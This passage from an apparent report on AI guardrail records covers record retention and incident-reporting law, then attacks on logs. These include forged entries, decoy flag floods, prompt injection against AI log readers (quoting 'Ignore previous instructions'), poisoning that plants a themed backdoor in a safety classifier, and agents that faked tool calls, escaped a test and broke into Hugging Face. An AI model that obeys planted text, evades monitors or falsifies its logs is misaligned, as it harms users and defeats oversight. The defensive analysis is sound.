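China's rules apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Its Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public. If a provider discovers that someone is using its service for illegal activity, it must warn or restrict the user, or withdraw the service, and it must keep the relevant records and report the matter to the authorities. Separate rules on synthetic media require providers to screen both what users enter and what the system produces.

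A blocked request may therefore reach the government in China, whereas in Europe it would normally stay inside the company. This gives investigators more evidence, but Chinese law also prohibits a wide range of political content. The same duty could require a company to keep and report a journalist's question about a protest as well as evidence of a planned fraud.

### When operators have to delete records

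The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any guardrail record that the operator can link to a person. Its data minimisation rule limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose. Its storage limitation rule lets the operator keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires. Possible future use is not a sufficient purpose, so the operator should be able to say why it keeps each field and for how long.

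People can also ask a company to erase their data, for example because the company no longer needs it. The company normally has one month to respond. It may refuse if EU or national law requires it to keep the data, so a bank could usually reject a request to erase a log entry that the AI Act requires. But the Act's six-month minimum does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise, and courts have not yet decided how the two laws interact. An operator can avoid much of the conflict by logging the required events without the full conversation.

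The GDPR also lets a company keep data that it needs to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. If the nurse who asked about missing fentanyl threatened to sue over the "illegal drugs" label on her account, the operator could keep her message, the score and the reviewer's notes until the dispute ended. It could not keep every user's conversations for ten years just in case one of them sues.

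Under Article 18 of the GDPR, the nurse can ask the operator to keep data that it no longer needs but that she needs for a legal claim. To comply, a service that automatically deletes messages after 30 days would need a way to put individual records on hold before it deletes them.

### How a lawsuit stopped OpenAI from deleting chats

In May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. *The New York Times* and other publishers had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and argued that deleted chats might contain evidence, since someone who used ChatGPT to read a paywalled article might delete the chat afterwards.

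OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users who weren't part of the dispute. A user could delete a conversation in June 2025 and see it disappear from the account while OpenAI kept a copy on a separate system. The order also created a difficulty under the GDPR, whose exception for legal duties covers duties under EU or member-state law. A US court order doesn't automatically qualify, so OpenAI would have had to rely on other grounds, such as the exception for legal claims.

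In October 2025, Judge Wang approved an agreement that ended, as of September 26, OpenAI's general duty to preserve new chats. OpenAI returned to its normal deletion schedule, but had to keep most of what it had already saved and continue preserving chats from accounts that the publishers identified. In November, the judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

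For more than four months, OpenAI kept chats that a great many people thought they had deleted, and the two sides ended up arguing over a sample. A random sample with the identities removed might have met much of the need from the start, although the publishers could not have used it to investigate particular accounts. Operators can prepare for similar orders by giving each record a deletion date and a field for any legal hold, including its reason and end date. Without these fields, an operator may have to suspend deletion for everyone to comply in time.

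### A compromise discovered in the ninth month

In this invented case, the AI Act's logging duties are already in force, and the bank uses its assistant to assess creditworthiness. It deletes all the assistant's logs after exactly six months.

On January 10, a loan applicant uploads a file containing a hidden instruction, which the assistant saves as a note. From then on, the assistant occasionally emails a customer's payslips to an outside address. An employee notices the address on October 1. By then, the oldest surviving log entry is from April 1, so the log no longer covers the upload.

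The bank finds 30 of these emails between April and October. At the same rate, the assistant would have sent about 13 more between January 10 and the end of March. About 9,000 customers used the assistant in those months, and unless the mail server kept its own records, the bank can't tell which of them the leak affected. It also can't tell how the instruction got in, because it no longer has the record of the guardrail's decision about the uploaded file.

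The GDPR gives the bank 72 hours to notify its data protection authority of a breach that puts people at risk. If the risk is high, the bank must also tell the people affected, so it may have to warn all 9,000 customers to reach the 13 whose data leaked. The early deletion was meant to protect customers, but this warning would make most of them worry about a leak that didn't involve them.

The first step on October 1 is to stop all deletion of the assistant's logs. Otherwise a three-week investigation would lose another three weeks of evidence, from April 1 to April 21.

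Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the six-month minimum may run out before anyone notices a gradual compromise, and suggest that companies may want to log more than the law requires. The bank could delete the text after six months and keep a short record for two years, containing the time, a numbered account, the tool the assistant used, a keyed hash of the recipient's address, any change to the assistant's memory, and the guardrail's verdict and versions. That record would have identified the 13 customers and led investigators back to the note from January 10. The two-year period is a guess, and the bank would have to justify it under the GDPR, preferably with evidence of how long similar compromises took to surface.

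### Five reporting duties compared

Deployers that identify a serious incident must immediately tell the system's provider, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets out the provider's own duty, which the table compares with four others. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has amended it to follow California's SB 53 closely.

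| Law or commitment | What triggers a report | Deadline | What the report contains | Can a blocked request trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days after awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The article lists no fields; a draft template asks for dates, details of the incident and more | Only if the block itself helps cause serious harm |
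| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9 (the most capable general-purpose models) | Similar harms, plus a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other harm | Dates, harm, chain of events, model, response and causes, including failed or evaded safeguards | Not alone, but a report may include related near misses |
| California, SB 53 (frontier models) | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | A user's request, no; a model's blocked action, possibly |
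| New York, RAISE Act (frontier models) | Close to California's | 72 hours | Date, why the event qualifies and a short description | As in California |
| US federal law on child sexual abuse material | Actual knowledge of apparent abuse material, child sex trafficking or enticement of a child | As soon as reasonably possible | The company's contact details and the facts; most details about the user are optional | Yes |

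The first four duties mostly depend on harm that has already happened. None of the five duties would clearly have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025, when the violence its reviewers were reading about had not yet happened.

The federal law on child sexual abuse is different because the duty to report depends on what the company knows. A company must report an uploaded abuse image to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once it knows what the image is, even if a guardrail blocked it. A classifier's score may not amount to knowledge, so the record should show whether a person or a match with a known image confirmed the finding. It is less clear whether a company must report a blocked written request, though it may voluntarily report abuse that appears planned or imminent. Once a company submits a report, it must preserve the contents for a year.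 The law doesn't require companies to search for such material.

California's law could cover a blocked action by the model itself. Suppose an agent tries to copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and falsifies its logs to hide the attempt, but a guardrail stops the copying. Even though nobody is hurt, the deception could be reportable if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. The record would therefore have to show whether the agent was being tested.

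Under Article 73, a provider may have to report a wrongly blocked request as a serious incident. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes a malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to serious harm. For example, a hospital might use an AI system to help decide which emergency patients to treat first. If the system's violence filter blocks a nurse's description of a stab wound and the patient dies waiting, the provider would probably have to report it within ten days. An operator that checked only for violations the filter missed would overlook this case.

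### When the deadline starts, and what not to change

The EU deadlines start when the company becomes aware of an incident, not when it happens, and the two can be days apart. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI identified its own agents a week after the attack ended. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a draft form, therefore has separate fields for the dates of the incident, the date and time it was detected, and the date the company realised it had to report it.

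Starting the deadline at awareness is fair to a company that could not have known sooner, but it rewards slow detection. A company that leaves a flag unread for two months still gets the full 15 days. Guardrail records can show the delay if they include when the first flag was raised and when someone first opened it.

Article 73 allows the provider to submit an incomplete first report and follow it with a complete one, so missing records are a poor reason not to report. The provider must also investigate without delay, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system during the investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

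In the poisoning case, the engineer should save a copy of policy version 48 and classifier 3.2 before restoring the threshold of 0.70. An urgent repair may not count as an investigation, but it could still destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* reports that companies could comment until November 7. Article 73 began to apply in August 2026, but it probably has little practical effect before December 2027, because the rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't apply until then.

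Banks will have fewer incidents to report under the AI Act than most companies. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, financial firms already report major technology incidents under another EU law, so they must file an extra report only for incidents involving fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan approvals and privacy violations. The bank that leaked its customers' payslips would probably have to file that extra report.

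The European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), does not cover the most capable general-purpose models. Their providers have a separate duty under Article 55 to track, document and report serious incidents. This duty covers the models behind ordinary chatbots, but applies only after a serious incident has happened. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the Commission's separate template for these reports and notes that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. Under the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply, companies also keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years.

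### What regulators are asking OpenAI and Anthropic

The attack on Hugging Face was the first big test of these rules. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that the EU's rules required OpenAI to report it, and note that OpenAI informed the AI Office. They warn that the rules may not cover future incidents. Because the rules emphasize harm, regulators might have had no right to a report if the agents had escaped their test environment but stopped just before damaging anyone's systems.

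*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the attack to argue for better rules on sharing information. California's law was already in force, but most of its reporting triggers require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining trigger, a model deceiving its developer, exempts tests designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability, so lawyers could argue about whether the exemption applied.

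The European Commission has since asked both companies for more information. According to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU, and how the companies changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on December 6. Formal investigations could begin that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

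It is unclear whether the Act covers these events. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach, and that some argue a research exemption excludes internal testing. If they are right, the Act would give the public more protection from a released model than from an unreleased one that escapes during a test.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its long-standing authority over unfair and deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, and CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Guardrail records matter in such a case even though no federal law requires companies to keep them. If a company advertises that it blocks dangerous requests but its own samples show that it misses 40% of them, those samples could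 help prove deception.

### Why near misses are worth reporting

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has proposed a common format for reports on AI incidents, with 29 criteria. The Commission's draft guidance aims to align with it, according to A&O Shearman. A shared format would help regulators notice when the same failure occurs in two countries, such as Spain and Japan. But the criteria mainly describe the harm, the people affected, and the system and its use, so a report based on them wouldn't show whether a guardrail missed a request narrowly or by a wide margin.

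The OECD, as quoted by Ezell and colleagues, distinguishes an incident, which leads to harm, from a hazard, which "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Most reporting laws cover only incidents. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), Wei and Heim compare reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries. They argue for a broader definition of incidents that includes events that could have caused harm. They found that only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California passed its reporting law two months later.

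Near misses are useful because they are more common than incidents that cause harm, and people can learn from them before anyone is hurt. But if every blocked request counted as a near miss, a service that blocks 2,000 requests a day would file 730,000 reports a year, nearly all of them about guardrails working as intended.

A better test is whether at least one safeguard failed before another succeeded. For example, the input check might allow a request for poison instructions, the main model might write them, and the output check might block them. If that happened 600 times in a year, the operator could report the total and describe only the few most dangerous cases. To find these 600, the operator needs records that link the input check, the model's answer and the output check for each request. If the log records only "blocked", the operator can't separate them from the other 729,400.

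A legal duty to report near misses might also discourage companies from looking for them. A company that samples its allowed requests carefully would report more near misses than a careless competitor, so it could look less safe. Reports should therefore include how many requests the company checked and how it chose them.

### How aviation protects people who report

Aviation has faced the same reluctance. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that the EU's Regulation 376/2014 makes reporting mandatory for some occurrences and voluntary for others. The system removes identities from the reports and generally protects people who report honest mistakes from punishment, but not if they committed wilful misconduct or showed severe disregard for an obvious risk. In the United States, pilots send voluntary reports to NASA rather than to the aviation regulator, which punishes violations. NASA removes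 the names, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot files within ten days.

Pustozerova and colleagues suggest a similar approach for Article 73. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a warning, because fears of exposing trade secrets contributed to under-reporting under that treaty.

Removing names works less well for AI companies than for pilots. Thousands of pilots could have misread the same instrument, but only a few companies develop the most capable models. A report about test agents that broke into Hugging Face would identify OpenAI even if it left out the company's name. Removing names would be more useful for employees, such as the engineer who raised the threshold or a reviewer who misjudged a flag.

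Protecting companies is also harder to justify. The families in Tumbler Ridge want to know who decided what to do about the shooter's account, and a broad rule that kept incident reports out of court could stop them from finding out. A narrower rule could keep a report confidential but leave the original guardrail and review records open to courts, so a company could not keep damaging facts out of court by moving them into a protected report.

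### Filling in an incident report from guardrail records

If the relative in Thursday's poisoning case died, and the model was capable enough for the EU Code of Practice to apply, the service would have to file its first report within ten days of learning that its model was involved.

| What the report asks for | Guardrail fields that supply it | Entry (invented) | What stays with the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
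| Dates | Time of the decision and of any linked requests | Thursday, 09:14 UTC | The user's unrelated activity |
| Detection | First flag, complaint or human review | No flag; police called a month later | Names of reviewers |
| Model and system | Main model, classifier and policy versions | Classifier 3.2, policy 48 | Model weights and code |
| Chain of events | Stage, verdict, final outcome and change log | Operator raised threshold; check allowed message; model answered | The full conversation |
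| Safeguards that failed | Score and threshold | Score 0.04 below the threshold | Exact rules, and prompts that still get through |
| Response | New policy version and its approval | Threshold restored on day 31 | Test results that would help attackers |

The operator would have to add details of the harm, because no guardrail field records a death. It would also have to use the main model's logs to explain why that model answered.

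The regulator should be able to see most of the last column if it has a good reason to ask, but those details don't belong in a standard report that many officials and agencies may read. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could attack a company just to make it disclose secrets in the incident report it must file. They recommend different levels of detail for public reports, attempts to reproduce an incident, and court cases. They also prefer fixed categories to written narratives, with each category broad enough to contain several reports. A narrower category, such as "poisoning advice to a pharmacist in Malta", might describe only one person.

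An investigator learns little from a fixed category such as "safeguard failure, severe". The report should at least specify whether the guardrail was off, gave a low score or was set too leniently, since each needs a different fix. It should also include the case number and the date the operator will delete the underlying records, so that a regulator who needs the conversation can request it in time.

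## Can users or AI agents corrupt the records?

The record in the poisoning case includes a message the suspect wrote. Operators can leave out or alter entries, but a user can corrupt a log by sending requests, without any access to the log itself. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that outsiders write parts of an ordinary cloud log, such as file names and the text a program sends to identify itself. A guardrail log may contain entire messages written by outsiders.

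Most of the evidence comes from experiments. Pustozerova and colleagues note that researchers have published much about attacks on AI systems, but few real incidents are on record. Attackers still find phishing and stolen passwords cheaper and more reliable than attacking AI systems.

### Forged log entries

Suppose a service keeps its log as plain text, with one line per entry. User 4471 sends a message that contains a line break, followed by text that imitates a log entry:

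```
14:02:07 user=4471 verdict=blocked text=hello
14:02:08 user=5120 verdict=blocked text=how do I make a weapon
```

The service wrote one entry, but the log appears to contain two, and the second falsely records a request from user 5120. Chained fingerprints help auditors detect later edits, but they would be little help here because the false line was there from the start.

MITRE's *CWE-117*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes how forged log lines can hide an attacker's tracks, distort statistics or implicate someone else, and how unexpected characters can make a log unreadable to other software. The entry dates from 2006 and refers to a real product that let attackers insert false log lines with false times. It gives no example involving a guardrail.

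The usual remedy is structured encoding, in which the software marks where each value begins and ends:

```
{"time":"14:02:07","user":"4471","verdict":"blocked",
 "text":"hello\n14:02:08 user=5120 verdict=blocked..."}
```

The line break is now the two characters "\n" inside the text field, so the forged entry is visibly part of the user's message. This works only if every program that reads the log uses the same encoding, and an employee who exports the log to plain text can bring the problem back. MITRE also recommends accepting only values that fit a strict pattern. This works for a user number or a language code, but no pattern can cover everything people may type into a chatbot.

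### Agents that can change their own logs

An agent with access to files may be able to edit its log directly. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) includes a test in which a user gives an agent a secret that ends up in the session log, then asks the agent to delete it from the log. In the attack on Hugging Face, some agents faked tool calls in their transcripts, apparently as small tests.

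A program separate from the agent should write the log. A gateway can record each tool call before passing it on, using credentials that the agent doesn't have. *A2AS* (2025), a security framework for agents, would let agents that analyse logs read them but not change them. But a gateway records only the calls that pass through it, and an agent can still give a false reason for a call.

Even a log that nobody can edit may be wrong if its contents depend on how the AI system behaves. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio asked Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it. Copilot did so, and the customer's audit log didn't show which file it had used. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that an employee could have used this to take confidential information to a competitor unnoticed. Korman found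 the flaw by accident, and another researcher had reported it a year earlier.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in August but told Korman that it did not plan to notify customers. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) agrees that the gap undermined the credibility of the audit system. Neither account identifies anyone who used the flaw to hide something, and missing entries would make such a person hard to find. It is safer for the program that opens a file to log the access, whatever the model writes in its answer.

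### Floods of decoy flags

An attacker can also hide a serious request among thousands of harmless ones that trigger the guardrail. MITRE's *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* describes attackers who create extra detections, or large numbers of minor events that need human approval, to waste reviewers' time. It cites no incident.

Suppose a service's reviewers can read 300 flags a day. On a normal day there are 600 flags, 30 of them serious. Then an attacker uses 20 accounts to add 5,400 decoys. The last column shows what happens if the operator limits each account to five flags a day in the review queue, assuming ordinary users stay below that limit.

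| | Normal day | Flood, no limit | Flood, limit of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags in the queue | 600 | 6,000 | 700 |
| Serious flags among them | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Serious flags in a random 300 | 15 | 1 or 2 | About 13 |

Reviewers should choose flags at random. If they always start with the highest scores, an attacker can fill the top of the queue with high-scoring decoys.

The limit should apply only to the queue, and the log should keep all 6,000 flags. Otherwise the attacker could send five decoys from an account and then make the real request without leaving a record. Reviewers should also sample the 5,300 flags left out of the queue, though reading 30 of them would give them only a 0.6% chance of finding one particular request. Investigating the 20 accounts as a group would be more effective.

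Those accounts should be easy to find, because they produced 90% of the day's flags. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* recommends checking whether a single customer or API key contributes an unusually large share of any statistic. An attacker with 2,000 accounts could defeat both measures by sending two or three decoys from each. The operator would then have to link the accounts before the limit could work.

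### Instructions aimed at an AI log reader

METR's researchers needed AI agents to read the Hugging Face transcripts, and operators with millions of records also need AI to read theirs. Text planted in a log entry can then act as an instruction to the model reading it, which is known as prompt injection.

The security company Tenable (2025) found this flaw in Gemini Cloud Assist, a Google product that explains logs to cloud customers. An attacker could put instructions in the part of a web request that normally identifies the browser. The log stored them, and the assistant followed them when a customer asked about the entry. The customer could see the planted text only by opening the entry's full details. Google has since fixed the flaw, according to SecurityWeek.

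In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often planted text misleads a model that sorts and summarises security logs. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, 200 artificial log entries per test, 120 of which recorded attacks and contained planted text. The table shows how often each of three kinds of planted text misled the model.

| Planted text and task | No defence | Log text labelled as untrusted | Labels, and suspicious phrases removed | Labels, and a fixed choice of answers |
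|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ignore previous instructions" (sorting) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| False claim to be a security administrator (sorting) | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Fake end of the log, then a false verdict (summarising) | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |

Labelling the text as untrusted helped a lot against false claims of authority but much less against the fake ending. The best defence cut the average success rate across all attacks and tasks from 26.6% to 11.8%. An operator that tested only the famous phrase in the first row would wrongly conclude that its log reader was safe.

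The misleading summaries were also hard to recognise. In the undefended test with the fake ending, the model left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, but it never explicitly called an attack harmless. A supervisor who read only the summary would have no reason to look further.

The risk is greater if the model can act on what it reads. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models that could try to run commands by giving them cloud logs containing harmful commands disguised as repair instructions. The models tried to run the exact planted command in between 0% of trials (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B). When Shah told the models to report their findings without fixing anything, Llama still tried to run the planted command in 30% of trials, but no other model exceeded 2%.

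Of the 32 attacks in these tests, Google's Model Armor guardrail detected none and Microsoft's Prompt Shield guardrail detected one, although both recognised the same text outside a log. Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't always act safely even when it noticed an attack. It detected planted text in 72% of trials but still tried to run some other dangerous command in 19%. Restricting what a log reader can do is therefore safer than relying on its judgment, and a model that reviews guardrail records seldom needs to run commands.

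Planted text can mislead an agent without looking like an instruction. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) sent test applications faulty requests so that the error logs would contain a believable but false explanation of the fault and a harmful repair. Agents using GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 chose the harmful repair in 90% of 180 trials. Ten standard prompt injections all failed in the setting where this attack worked best. Some agents added correct details about the server to the false explanation, which would make it more convincing to a human supervisor.

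Structured encoding doesn't prevent this, because the false explanation can still be in its proper field. Pasquini and colleagues instead removed user-written content from the logs before the agent read them. This blocked the attacks without making the agents worse at their normal work, since engineers can usually diagnose a server fault without knowing what users typed. But the user's text is often the main evidence in a guardrail record.

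An operator can still limit how much of that text the model sees. Ordinary software can count blocks or compare scores with thresholds, and the model can open a message only when a question depends on its wording. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that agents' records contain identifiers, fingerprints and labels, with pointers to the full content, mainly to reduce storage costs. The same design would also keep most planted text away from an AI reader.

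Newer models may well resist these attacks better. The false explanations misled GPT-4.1 in 84% of trials, compared with 96% for the older GPT-4o. In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) tested AI assistants that examine seized computers and found a similar pattern, with planted notes misleading larger models less often. Their demonstrations used small models and single runs, so the results show only that the attacks are possible.

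In one demonstration, a note described two photographs of rhinoceroses as pictures of triceratopses. The model could not view the photographs, and it told the examiner that there were no rhinoceros pictures. Giving the models access to the images stopped the attack for one of the two models tried. In another test, a model mentioned a possible attack in its written reasoning but still contacted an outside address named in the note, which could have alerted the suspect.

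Human review solves the problem only if the reviewer sees the same text as the model. White text on a white page is invisible to a person but readable by software, and a busy reviewer may see only the model's summary. Pandey and Bhujang suggest requiring the model to cite the fields that support any verdict of "harmless". Planted text can affect which evidence the model cites, so people should also read a random sample of the original messages it cleared.

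### Flagged requests that poison a classifier

Operators use flagged requests to improve their guardrails, which gives attackers a way to influence later versions. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied Rapid Response, a method they say Anthropic uses. When a new jailbreak gets past a classifier, a language model writes variations of it, and the developer retrains the classifier on them.

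The attack hides instructions to that language model inside a working jailbreak. The model then writes examples the attacker has chosen, and they enter the training data labeled "unsafe". In the main experiments, 18 submissions were enough to poison about 1% of the 6,000 training examples.

The attacker can use poisoning to make the classifier block harmless requests. After one attack, it blocked 98% of harmless questions about professional law. After another, it blocked every multiple-choice question. Without poisoning, it blocked almost none of either kind. On average, attacks on one subject caused false alarms on only 4.7% of questions about other subjects, so an attack could make the AI unusable for a small field without changing the overall block rate much.

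A second version creates a secret way past the guardrail. The attacker takes harmless texts about a theme, such as Harry Potter, removes the references to it and gets the remaining text labelled unsafe. The classifier learns to treat the theme as a sign of safety. The poisoned classifier missed 87% of harmful requests that came with a passage about Harry Potter, compared with 6% for a classifier trained without the poisoned examples. With another theme, the miss rate reached 96%. Daily test requests wouldn't reveal the weakness unless one mentioned the theme.

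Huang and colleagues tested two defences. In the first, a model screened each jailbreak before the variation step. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned jailbreaks and wrongly rejected 3.8% of the clean ones. At that rate, an attacker would need about 175 submissions to get 18 through, which is harder but still feasible. In the second, a model trained to resist prompt injection wrote the variations, and the false alarm rate on legal questions fell from 98% to zero. However, the test used a fixed attack text, which a determined attacker would adapt.

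So far this is a laboratory result, and it doesn't show that anyone has poisoned a working guardrail. An operator can reduce the risk by quarantining flagged requests until someone has checked them, and by limiting how many training examples can come from one account or group of linked accounts. Each generated example should also include the identifier of the request it came from, so that if reviewers later discover 18 poisoned submissions, the operator can remove the 50 or so examples based on them and retrain. However, quarantine lets a new jailbreak keep working while its examples wait for approval.

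### Attacks on incident reports

Incident reports depend on these records, and Pustozerova and colleagues worry that an attacker who knows a reporting scheme could keep an attack out of the report. For example, suppose a scheme covered only the 72 hours before an incident. If the mortgage assistant saved the false note on Monday and emailed the payslips on Friday, the report on the emailed payslips would leave out the note. An operator can keep a longer log than the report requires, but it still has to decide how far back to look.

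Disclosing only what each reader needs helps protect against attackers who cause an incident in order to expose the victim's secrets. Publishing totals instead of individual reports can still leak information. Suppose a regulator publishes a category only when it contains at least five reports. A company could file four false reports in a narrow category. If the category is then published, the company learns that someone else has reported an incident of that kind. Counting organisations instead of reports, and checking who they are, would make this much harder.

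Pustozerova and colleagues add that people could hide confidential data inside long reports, and that an AI agent that writes or analyses reports could be tricked into revealing secrets. These experts' warnings are not based on documented cases, but they are still a good reason to have a person compare an AI-written report with the original records before it leaves the company.

### Labelling where each value came from

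An investigator who finds a suspicious sentence in a record needs to know whether a user, an agent or the operator's software supplied it. The next table labels the values in an invented record of an agent's blocked tool call.

| Value | Source of the value | Component that wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Time: 14:02:07 UTC | Gateway's clock | Gateway |
| User's message | User 4471, untrusted | Gateway |
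| Reason for the tool call: "customer asked for a copy" | Agent, unverified | Gateway |
| Raw score: 0.91 | Classifier 3.2 | Guardrail service |
| Summary of the request | Language model, based on the user's message, untrusted | Review software |
| Fitness for training: quarantined | Default rule; no reviewer yet | Training-data service |

Records need separate fields for the source of a statement and the system that wrote it down, because a reliable gateway can accurately record a false statement from an agent. If only the gateway were listed, a reader might treat the agent's reason for the call as a fact. The gateway still needs to be listed, because an investigator otherwise couldn't tell whether the agent had been able to edit the entry afterwards.

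The operator's software must assign these labels itself and never copy them from the text, since a user can type "source: security team". A summary should also carry the least trusted label among its sources. Otherwise, a model could repeat planted text in its summary, and the next AI to read it would see it labeled as a trusted statement from the operator's software.

The training field should start as "quarantined" and change to "approved" or "rejected" only with a reviewer's name and a date. Rejecting a request should keep it out of the training data but not delete it from the log, because a request that is unfit for training can still be excellent evidence.

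## Can outsiders check that the operator's records are complete?

The company that runs the service has more control over the log than a user who plants a false line in it. The company can leave out whole entries, and it decides what the labels mean and which totals to publish. Regulators, customers and journalists often see only those totals, so they need a way to check the records independently.

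### Three ways to improve the figures

Suppose an AI service receives 1,000 requests in a month that break its policy. It blocks 600 and answers 400, so it catches 60%. The operator may want a higher percentage because a regulator is investigating it or a large customer is comparing it with a competitor.

| What the company does | What the log shows | Apparent share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600 of 1,000 blocked | 60% |
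| Relabels 200 of the answered requests as harmless | 600 of 800 blocked | 75% |
| Omits 300 of the answered requests | 600 of 700 blocked | 86% |
| Blocks 3,000 trivial requests and counts them as violations | 3,600 of 4,000 blocked | 90% |

An operator could block trivial requests without omitting or inventing any log entries. For example, it could set its guardrail to block mild swear words, and every block in the log would be real.

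Records can also go missing by accident. For example, a logger might crash whenever an image is very large. If the missing records make the company's figures look better, the company has little reason to fix the logger quickly.

### What outsiders could count in the Grok case

Around the start of January 2026, people used X's chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the number of sexualised images at just over three million, including images of men and children.

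According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), the group randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted publicly over those 11 days. It estimated that about 23,000 of the 4.6 million showed children. That is 0.5%, or roughly 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone means the true number could be between about 18,000 and 28,000.

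Both estimates were possible only because Grok posted the images publicly. Outsiders couldn't count the requests it refused or the images it made in private. Reuters' *Musk says unaware of Grok generating explicit images of minors* reports that Elon Musk said Grok's programming made it refuse illegal requests, but nobody outside the company could check how often it did.

*Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that X announced new restrictions on January 14. Nine reporters then tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Grok still produced sexualized images at times, even when the reporters warned it that the people in them did not consent. The reporters could show that the safeguards sometimes failed, but not how often they failed for other users.

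Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on January 12 and sent the company legally binding requests for information the following week. A company that doesn't answer accurately, completely and on time can expect a fine (Ofcom, 2026). However, UK law did not let Ofcom investigate the creation of illegal images by the Grok service that is separate from X. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced another investigation on January 26.

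Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows the case still open in October, with no findings on whether X broke its duties on illegal content. Even with its powers, Ofcom can't get records of refusals that X never logged, and it needs some way to notice if X leaves out existing records.

### From a hash chain to a Merkle tree

An operator that controls the whole log can still delete an entry from a hash chain and recalculate every later fingerprint, or hash. But if the operator gives the latest hash to a regulator every midnight, the regulator will notice that the recalculated one is different.

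Checking a long chain takes a lot of work. To confirm that entry 6,200 belongs to a log of 10,000 entries, the regulator has to recalculate almost 4,000 hashes. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, needs far fewer. For a log of eight entries, the software works as follows:

1. It hashes each entry, which gives h1 to h8.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four.
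3. It repeats this until only one hash, called the root, is left.

root = H(H(H(h1, h2), H(h3, h4)), H(H(h5, h6), H(h7, h8)))

Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that the eighth entry is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: h7, the hash for entries 5 and 6, and the hash for entries 1 to 4. The regulator calculates h8 from the entry itself, combines it with the other three in order and compares the result with the root. The same proof for a log of a million entries needs only 20 hashes.

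The regulator can also check that the log has only grown. If it grows from eight entries to 16, the old root becomes the left half of the new tree:

new root = H(old root, root of entries 9 to 16)

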